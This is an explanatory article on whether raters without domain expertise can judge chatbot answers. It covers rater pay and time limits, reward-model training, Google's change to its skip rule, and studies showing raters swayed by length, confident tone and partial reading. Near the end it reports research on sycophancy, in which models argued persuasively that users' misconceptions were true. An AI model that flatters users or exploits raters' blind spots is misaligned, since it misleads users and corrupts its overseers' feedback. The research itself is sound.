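# Should people without domain expertise rate AI answers in coding, mathematics and other specialist fields?

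## What do raters of AI answers do, and why does their expertise matter?

Companies such as OpenAI and Google pay people, usually through outsourcing firms, to judge their AI chatbots' answers. A rater, also called an annotator or labeller, reads what a user asked and what the chatbot answered, then scores the answer or picks the better of two. The company uses these judgements to train the chatbot further or to find out how well it works.

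People ask chatbots about tax law, tumours, integrals and broken code, and the person assigned to rate an answer may know nothing about the subject. Domain expertise is the training or work experience needed to check an answer's content in its field. A nurse has it for many questions about drugs but probably not for a proof in number theory. Firms hire generalist raters without testing them for expertise in the field at hand, and choose specialist raters for a degree, work experience or tested skill in that field.

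The workforce is large, though nobody outside the companies has an exact count. A union organiser quoted in Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Some projects for OpenAI have more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document reported by the technology outlet 404 Media and cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

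### One rating from start to finish

A rating begins with a prompt, the text that a user typed. Some prompts come from real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

According to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a summary of that investigation in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, the rater first reads the request and works out what the user wanted. The rater then reads ChatGPT's answers, scores them from 1 to 7 and writes down what suits the request and what does not. Several criteria concern manner, such as mechanical prose, misplaced emoji, excessive flattery, or a chatbot that presents itself as a person with experiences and feelings. A careful reader can judge most of these without a degree.

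Google's raters have done a different task, which researchers call a preference comparison. In this task, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and sometimes by how much. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* describes raters who saw a prompt with two chatbot answers and had to pick the better one. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, a Bloomberg report on Gemini's predecessor, Alba (2023) describes a rater who compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rated them for helpfulness and relevance. The six-point guidelines for helpfulness included specificity, coherence and how fresh the information was.

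Raters also had to make sure that the answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading. The guidelines required only the rater's "current knowledge or quick web search" for this, and the instructions for helpfulness ratings added that "you do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer, to the question of who Michael Jackson is, dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed the error as minor, which is reasonable for that question. But they also included an example about lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose, where one wrong number can make the whole answer unusable.

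A rater might be shown two answers to such a question. Answer A gives the correct dose in one plain sentence. Answer B gives a dose several times too high, but has neat headings and a reassuring last line. A pharmacist would probably spot the error in seconds. A former schoolteacher with three minutes for the task might look the dose up and catch the error, or might never realise that the dose needed checking. If he picks B because it reads better, the company records a vote that looks exactly like a pharmacist's. The headings and reassuring tone are surface cues, which are features a reader can see without expertise.

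The raters Alba interviewed did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. The second unknown matters because the harm a bad rating can do depends on where it goes.

### Ratings that train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a separate model that the developer has already trained on human ratings to predict how a rater would score an answer. Developers need it because training requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

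A rater who compares two answers gives no score, only a choice. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a number, its reward, and the rewards of answers A and B fix how likely a rater is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

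Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, the probability that A wins is one half. When A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probability as rewards of 1 and 0.

During training, the developer knows which answers the raters chose but not the rewards, so the developer adjusts the reward model until the formula gives those choices a high probability. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. Each vote for an answer pushes its reward up relative to the other answer's.

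The formula has no term for who cast the vote. Unless the developer adds a way to tell raters apart, the pharmacist's choice carries the same weight as the schoolteacher's guess or a vote from someone who is not trying. One contractor who had trained models for several firms described to 404 Media either choosing at random or purposely picking the worst output, according to International Business Times. Firms check for bad work, but checkers can only catch problems they are able to recognise.

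Expertise matters in training mainly because the reward model learns to predict which answer raters will prefer. Raters' preferences are roughly what a developer needs to judge a birthday poem, but they help identify the correct drug dose only to the extent that raters can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Ratings that measure a product

The same kind of comparison can serve as a test. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the outsourcing firm Telus, describes one such test in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of technology workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google runs the same search through two versions of its search algorithm and shows him the results side by side. He ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. A company can compare two versions of a chatbot in the same way, using the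 votes to see which version raters prefer but not to adjust the model itself.

Guesses do less harm here if they split evenly between the two versions. Suppose that knowledgeable raters would prefer version X to version Y in 60 comparisons out of 100, but raters are guessing on a fifth of the tasks, spread evenly over the set. If half of the guesses go each way, X's share drops from 60 percent to 58 and X still wins. If every guesser instead picks the longer answer, and Y gives longer answers, X's share drops to 48 percent and the company wrongly concludes that Y is better.

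A bias that many raters share therefore distorts measurement as well as training, but its effects spread further in training. A biased measurement can lead to a bad choice between two existing versions of a chatbot. When the same bias gets into a reward model, training pushes the chatbot to do more of whatever the raters who guessed liked, across all its answers.

### Who does the work, and on what terms

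GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies many of the people who rate Google's AI products in the United States. It had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January, according to Fraizer. Generalist raters there started at $16 an hour. "Super raters" earned $20 an hour or more for the same kind of work, usually because they had a master's or doctoral degree.

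A degree of that sort is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools. His background suited grading and rewriting answers, but it would not let him check a claim in cardiology. A super rater is a specialist rater only when the task matches the degree, and the firms do not always arrange that. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had wanted experts in specific areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Another interviewee, an expert in business, said that a reviewer with no expertise in the subject had marked them down and that they then had to appeal.

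Pay for generalists has moved little. Alba reported rates as low as $14 an hour in 2023. In 2025 AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, not all of whom rate chatbots, and found a median of $15. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a Guardian investigation from September 2025, which reported that GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21. People without special expertise were checking answers on astrophysics, architecture and medical guidance. One of them, under pressure to go faster, edited material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone newly diagnosed sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing.

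Some work pays far more, with a rater on OpenAI's Project Lily reporting over $50 an hour, according to Báo Gia Lai. Bianet's October 2026 *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write prompts and grade outputs for AI companies. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants. The industry has turned towards such specialists in the last few years, though generalist work continues.

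Raters at both levels have little time for each task. Bard's raters had deadlines of as little as three minutes in 2023, and Search Engine Land reports a range from 60 seconds to several minutes. One rater quoted there described "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task", and others admitted to guessing on technical subjects. In the 2025 survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor on Google projects described spending a whole day fact-checking at five minutes a task.

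Raters can lose pay when they exceed a task's time limit. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that ten minutes spent on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. Specialists are also affected. Soon after a communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria joined, a client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Google disputed Bard workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for exceeding time targets.

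These accounts come largely from people with grievances. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so its percentages may not hold for data workers in general. Still, reporters and researchers working separately over three years describe much the same time limits. These limits matter because raters who lack expertise make up for it mainly by looking things up. Someone with an hour and a good reference work may be able to check a drug dose, or at least find out that the question is beyond them. A rater with only three minutes has to rely on what they already know and on how the answer looks.

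### The GlobalLogic skip rule

Until December 2024, the guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate the prompt. A skip rule is an instruction that says when a rater may or must decline a task. Under the old rule, a rater with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology, an example given in Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

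TechCrunch first reported that Google had then changed the rule, citing internal guidance it had seen, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* compared the old and new wording. Under the revised guidelines, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were told to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they had no knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task, but only if a large part of the information was missing or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form.

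One contractor objected that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The contractor assumed that skipped tasks went to someone better, a practice known as routing. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe the earlier policy as passing tasks to people with more knowledge. Neither account shows how often a suitable rater was available, and the case for or against skipping depends heavily on that.

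Google answered that raters give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as on content. A spokesperson added that the new wording should not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since Google was asking people to rate only the parts they understood, and a rater can report a formatting problem in an answer on cardiology without knowing any cardiology. That is true, but it leaves open how useful such style ratings are. Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help it measure how well its systems work.

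This second point depends on whether GlobalLogic's ratings are used to train Gemini or only to measure it. If they only measure it, a generalist's guess about a heart drug makes a test result less reliable, but the model doesn't learn from it. Google could even exclude that rating if the rater noted that they didn't know the subject and somebody read the note. If the ratings do train a reward model, the same guess slightly influences what Gemini tells people about heart drugs. The press was alarmed by this possibility, and Google's reply in effect denies that the ratings are used for training.

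Outsiders can't easily tell how far to believe Google's denial. The company has been fairly consistent. It told Bloomberg in 2023 that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and it told the Guardian much the same in 2025. But the 2023 statement also said that raters work on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". The denial also covers only direct effects. If a company uses ratings to choose between two versions of a model, those ratings shape its product even if no reward model is trained on them.

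Google trains on human preferences. Its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford research centre's effort to document how companies build their models, list human preference data among the material it uses after the first stage of training. The passage does not identify who supplied that data. If Levario's account is right, some of the work at GlobalLogic also fed into training. He says he drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products, as well as grading and rewriting answers. None of this contradicts a narrow statement about ratings, but the statement covers less of the raters' work than a casual reader might suppose.

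Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that same week, which tests whether a model's answer is accurate with respect to a text supplied with the question. This is useful, but it does not test whether an answer about cardiology is right when no text is supplied, which is where a rater's own knowledge would count.

There seems to be no public account of whether the rule still applied in 2026, or of how it affected the quality of the ratings or of Gemini's answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity warned in 2025 that the change risked making the product less accurate, but they did not measure any effect. To find one, somebody would have to take ratings of the same specialist prompts made under the old and new rules, and compare both sets with the judgments of people who know the field. Google could run that comparison, but it does not appear to have published one.

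## Can non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the chance of rolling at least one six in four rolls of a die. Answer A explains that each roll has a one-in-six chance and that there are four rolls, so the chance is 4 × 1/6, or about 67 percent. Answer B works out the chance of rolling no six at all and subtracts it from 1:

1 − (5/6)⁴ = 1 − 625/1296 ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent

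Both answers are short and fluent. B is right.

To pick B for a good reason, a rater has to know why adding the chances fails. Adding works only when the events can't happen together, but a player can roll more than one six in four tries. Adding counts those runs more than once, so the total is too high. B avoids this by using the chance of rolling no six. That requires all four rolls to miss, and because the rolls don't affect each other, the four chances of 5/6 multiply.

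A rater who has forgotten all of this can still catch the mistake by trying A's method on other numbers. For six rolls it gives 100 percent, though anyone who has played board games knows that six rolls don't guarantee a six. For seven rolls it gives 117 percent, which is impossible. This test takes ten seconds and needs no formula, but the rater has to think of it. The rater could also roll a real die, since a hundred sets of four rolls would usually be enough to tell 52 percent from 67. A web search would be quicker, because this is a standard textbook question. Searching would help less if the user had asked about the failure rate of the pumps in their own factory, where an answer could make the same mistake with different numbers.

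A rater who does none of this has only the wording to go on, and A's explanation is probably the easier one to follow.

### Answering, checking and comparing

Solving the dice problem, checking one solution to it and choosing between two solutions are different tasks, and a person can be good at one and bad at another.

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. Finding a number x for which x³ + 2x = 33 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 3 fits, since 27 + 6 = 33. In the dice question, a rater who wants to be certain that 52 percent is right has to do most of the work of solving the problem. A rater can also reject an answer after finding one bad step, but approving it means vouching for every step.

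Comparing two answers gives the rater a clue that checking a single answer does not. A rater who sees only the 67 percent answer may have no reason to doubt it, but if he sees it next to 52, he knows that at least one of them is wrong and has a reason to look closer. However, he can choose the better answer without finding out whether either is correct, and if both are wrong, his vote still makes one of them the winner.

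Scores on the two tasks also mean different things. In a comparison where one answer is better, a rater guessing at random will pick it half the time. When raters judge answers one at a time and 90 percent are correct, a rater who approves every answer unread will be right 90 percent of the time but never catch an error. A figure such as "70 percent accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and what blind guessing would have scored.

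### Checking one answer

The results for lay people checking medical answers are discouraging. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, already an old model by then. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these judgments to sort 56 percent of the AI answers into a high-accuracy group and 44 percent into a low-accuracy group.

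In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They rated 95 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers as valid, but also 87 percent of the low-accuracy ones, which physicians had doubts about, and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale of trust, the high-accuracy answers averaged 4.26 and the low-accuracy ones 4.06. Participants favored the more accurate answers, but the difference was too small to be much use for training a reward model or guiding a product team.

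One of the HealthTap questions suggests why lay readers miss so many errors. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help, though there was no guarantee. A lay reader has no reason to doubt that answer, especially since it sounds modest.

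The participants also had little sense of when they were wrong. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, and their confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not. This gives reason not to rely on raters' confidence in their own judgments, although guessing who wrote an answer is a different task from spotting a medical error.

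There are good reasons not to take the 87 percent at face value. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians went into the low-accuracy group, so a participant who called it valid may not have been wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who judged the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, saw no significant difference in accuracy, so some of the low-accuracy labels may reflect distrust of AI. Participants were also asked to imagine being the patient, whereas raters are usually told to look for mistakes. A rater with those instructions and a search engine might do better.

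Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested something closer to that with code. They recruited 12 people who could program (11 university students and one software engineer), with three to eight years' experience. Participants saw questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each question came with the accepted human answer and one from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Participants rated how correct each answer was and chose the one they preferred.

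Each participant had 20 minutes and completed about five questions on average, or about four minutes per pair of answers. They could search the web, read documentation and use any other resources except Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. They could also run the code, and all of them ran at least some of it. Participants were free to skip unfamiliar topics, but otherwise their conditions resembled those of the paid raters in the previous section.

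ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, and the participants recognised incorrect answers 61 percent of the time. On average, they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's, and they preferred the human answer in 65 percent of cases. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent if they had picked its answers at random. With so few questions the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers mainly when they were correct.

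The kinds of error partly explain why tools did not help them. Kabir and colleagues also checked 517 ChatGPT answers themselves and found incorrect information in 52 percent. Only 2 percent of the mistakes in code were syntax errors, which a computer reports when someone runs the program, while nearly half were logic errors. For example, ChatGPT could write a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10. The loop never runs, and no error message appears. The most common mistakes overall were conceptual, where ChatGPT misunderstood what the user needed. One user had trouble with the file upload area of a web page, and ChatGPT gave advice on file paths and server settings when the page only needed the right label on one input field. Running the code won't reveal that kind of mistake unless the rater understands the question.

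Time matters too. The researchers spent about 216 hours labelling those 517 answers, or roughly 25 minutes each. That included notes on wordiness and completeness, but it is still far more than four minutes for two answers, or the three minutes that some of Google's contractors had.

Six of the 12 participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it. This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help. With only 12 people and eight questions, the study could have detected only a large effect, and participants could skip the topics they knew least about, where an effect would have been easiest to see. All the participants also had some programming skill. A rater who cannot program could not use most of the tools they had, and would probably miss more than the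 39 percent they missed.

### Choosing between two answers

At first sight, non-experts seem to do better when they compare answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them. To check these votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model (Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo). They asked experts to judge the same pairs without knowing which model had written which answer, and to check facts carefully with a search engine. The experts took three to five minutes over each pair.

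Users and experts agreed in 73 to 83 percent of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 90 percent of the Llama contests and 79 percent of the GPT-3.5 contests. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the users' votes were decent, and attributed most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Those percentages flatter the users, because the contests were so one-sided. The first expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89 percent of the contests with Llama. Leaving ties aside, a voter who picked GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading a word would have matched that expert 89 percent of the time. Real users managed 73 percent. A fairer benchmark is how often two people would agree if each favoured GPT-4-Turbo as often as they really did but chose the individual contests at random. For the users and the first expert that comes to

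0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

which is slightly more than the agreement they actually reached. The other three pairings of users and experts beat this benchmark by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, but it shows how little of an agreement rate near 75 percent need come from reading the answers.

The users' votes got the overall result right. GPT-4-Turbo won clearly with both users and experts, although users rated its opponents more favorably. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, for instance, it won 76 percent of contests with users and 83 and 89 percent with the two experts. User votes may be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is stronger.

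The test has a more basic problem as evidence on whether raters can judge specialist answers. The "experts" were Berkeley graduate students, not specialists in the topic of each question, and the topics ranged from poetry to medicine. Part of their advantage may have come from being told to check the facts, which users were not required to do. The users were also voting on questions they had chosen to ask, and many probably knew something about the subject, whereas paid raters do not choose their prompts.

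Users did even better in a similar check in *VisionArena* (2024), where people ask models about images. Leaving out ties, users agreed with experts in 72 percent of comparisons, and experts agreed with each other in 77 percent. With ties included, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. The experts' votes also ranked the models in much the same order as the users' votes, with a correlation of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same order. These experts were PhD students who labelled the answers by their own preference. Ordinary users seem to like the same answers as PhD students, which is reassuring for a popularity ranking, but both groups could be making the same mistakes.

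MultiPref, a public dataset of preference comparisons, allows a more direct comparison of experts and non-experts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that four people of differing expertise judged each pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, counts 10,461 comparisons and describes the four as two ordinary crowdworkers and two domain experts who had passed a screening. Because all four saw the same pair, any difference between the groups cannot be due to one group getting harder questions. Kaufmann and colleagues used the data to train reward models, not to find out which group judged better.

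Jha compared experts' verdicts directly with crowdworkers'. With only two people on each side, a group often splits, and the result then depends on how one resolves the split. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these, counting "tie" as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. The rate of disagreement across the whole dataset is probably higher, since comparisons on which each group is unanimous tend to be the easy ones.

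The 9.2 percent measures how often experts and crowdworkers differed, not how often the crowd was wrong, because nobody had established which answers were correct. When Jha ran the same analysis on another dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who had built the benchmark and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5 percent of cases. The datasets are too different for a strict comparison, but if two well-qualified groups contradict each other nearly as often as experts and crowdworkers do, much of the difference in MultiPref may have little to do with expertise. The experts in MultiPref also often disagreed among themselves.

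Most of the differences also cancelled out in the totals, and both groups in MultiPref ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against taking much comfort from this, because adjacent models in a ranking of only six tend to be far apart. He estimates that switching from one group of raters to the other would move at least one model in 28 percent of six-model rankings and 86 percent of ten-model rankings. A developer who trains a reward model on the individual votes can't rely on the differences cancelling out.

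### When the systems get better

Most of these results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain are often harder to spot. Machine translation went through a similar change some years earlier, and researchers in that field had experts and non-experts rate the same translations.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score news translations from WMT 2020, an annual contest between translation systems. There were 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each in ten versions, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Both groups used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar, and could see the surrounding document. All the raters were native speakers of the target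 language.

These are some of the average scores for Chinese into English, with each version's rank out of ten:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| DeepMind (machine) | 5.07 (3rd) | 3.97 (8th) |
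| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. The crowdworkers gave almost everything a score of about 5, so tiny differences decided their order.

The crowd did better on German. Crowdworkers and professionals agreed on the two best versions and on the bottom four, in the same order. They disagreed mainly about a version in which linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above all the machine translations, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. Even where the crowdworkers got the order right, they saw much smaller differences.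 Their best and worst average scores for German were less than half a point apart, while the professionals' were 1.84 points apart.

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers gave one. Averaging more ratings makes a ranking more stable, but it would not spread out scores that are all clustered around 5. There was also no answer key. Freitag and colleagues used a separate set of professional translators as their standard, who marked each error and labelled it as major or minor. Anyone who reads both languages can check a marked error, which is not possible with a bare score of 5. This partly answers the objection that professionals merely agreed with other professionals.

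The contest's official rankings also matched the professionals' error marking poorly. For Chinese, the raters were crowdworkers who compared each machine translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese original, and their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals' marking. For German, the raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they put the free paraphrase last. People with relevant backgrounds can evidently still produce bad rankings if the procedure is poor, so hiring them is not enough on its own.

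Crowd ratings once seemed adequate for judging translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting them used older systems, and that the findings might not carry over to better ones. Freitag and colleagues explain that inexperienced raters can provide a useful signal while translations are poor, but as quality rises, that signal can get lost in the raters' noise and bias. An untrained reader can see that a garbled sentence is worse than a clear one, but choosing between two clear sentences, one of which has the meaning slightly wrong, takes someone who knows both languages well.

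The same thing could easily happen with chatbots, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a rater catches 61 percent of wrong answers, as Kabir's programmers did, and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If 52 answers in 100 are wrong, he rejects about 32 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, so most of his rejections are right. If a better model gets only 5 in 100 wrong, he rejects about 3 wrong answers and nearly 10 correct ones. Three quarters of his rejections are now mistakes, although his skill hasn't changed.

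In practice his catch rate would probably fall as well, because obvious errors tend to disappear first. As models improve, a rater comparing answers also sees fewer pairs in which one is plainly wrong and more in which both are right or differ in a detail that only a specialist would notice. He still has to choose one, and increasingly he can see differences only in how they are written.

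## What sways raters who cannot check the content?

Raters who cannot tell which of two answers is right still have to pick one to finish the task, so they may choose based on surface cues such as length, headings and a confident tone. They may not notice they are doing this, because people often form an early impression of a text and then judge its details to match.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) occasionally showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt, to check that the workers were paying attention. Such an answer is off topic but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told workers to judge the facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked it down on factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers had already decided the answer was bad and then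 found more wrong with it.

Some faults are also much easier to spot than others. The workers agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). When a separate group scored the answers for overall quality, refusals lowered the scores most and factual errors lowered them much less.

### Confident wording

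In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers. They had several models, including Llama 2, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of the prompts carried a hidden instruction to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. For the authoritative version, the model had to respond "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

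| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had the most errors, but the researchers found the fewest errors in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Even if every error the workers reported was real, they caught at most about 9 percent of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with 57 percent of the faulty cautious ones. Complex language didn't have this effect, since workers found errors about equally often in simple and complex answers.

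The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks. The 300 answers covered five styles, with only about 60 for each, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be partly luck. The crowd's figures combine several workers' verdicts, so the others may have outvoted a worker who spotted an error. I would not expect any of this to explain a gap as large as the one between 2 and 25 percent.

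Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show that the assertive tone raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more certain.

### Long answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested the effect of length using answers with planted errors. They had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. The raters, 377 crowd workers and 20 people with master's degrees, compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, although its members had no special knowledge of the topics.

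The votes produced Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everybody starts at 1000 and gains points by beating opponents. The ratings predict what share of the points A should take from B, counting a tie as half a win:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here are six of the 12 kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowdworkers | People with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
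| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among crowd raters, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. Among master's graduates, the drops were 133 and 270 points. If a long answer with major errors were compared with a short correct one, the Elo formula implies that the long answer would win 58 percent of the time with the crowd and 31 percent with the graduates, counting a tie as half a win.

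Most of these errors were easy to spot. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters don't need a degree to question that, so some crowdworkers were probably not reading carefully, even though the site made them wait 20 seconds before they could vote. The results therefore reflect the raters' effort as much as their knowledge. A generalist who rates an answer on cardiology may lack the knowledge to judge it and also put in too little effort.

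Wu and Aji also asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This didn't help the crowd much. Short correct answers got 963 points for accuracy, and short answers with major errors got 955.

### What raters read

A long answer can impress someone who hasn't finished reading it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people on each pair. The researchers blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. This recorded what each person read and in what order.

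Participants rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They went back to the answer they chose in 38 percent of cases and to the rejected one in 25 percent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 percent finished on the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues think people were confirming their choice before submitting it, although a second look could also have helped them decide.

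A rater who stops halfway through a specialist answer can miss the result, which is often at the end. A proof reaches its conclusion there, and a medical answer may leave the exceptions until last. The rater can still see that the answer is long and detailed.

But the study had no record of which answers were correct, so it can't show that anyone missed an error by skipping. People who read less of the text were no more likely to disagree with the others. Reading through a blurred screen is also slow, which may itself encourage skipping.

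### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Some answers appeal to people by telling users they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. For each prompt, a model wrote one reply explaining why the user was wrong and another arguing persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up.

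The misconceptions ranged from "sound can travel through a vacuum" to "probability density at a given point can never exceed one". The second is false because density measures how concentrated probability is around a point. If a number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 0.5, for example, the density is 2 throughout that range. The claim can still sound right to someone who remembers that a probability can't exceed one.

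Crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. To make the test severe, the researchers told the model to deceive and picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each false reply, so ordinary chatbot mistakes should be easier to catch. They measured difficulty by how likely an older chatbot, Claude 2, rated each misconception to be true, which is only a rough guide to what people find hard.

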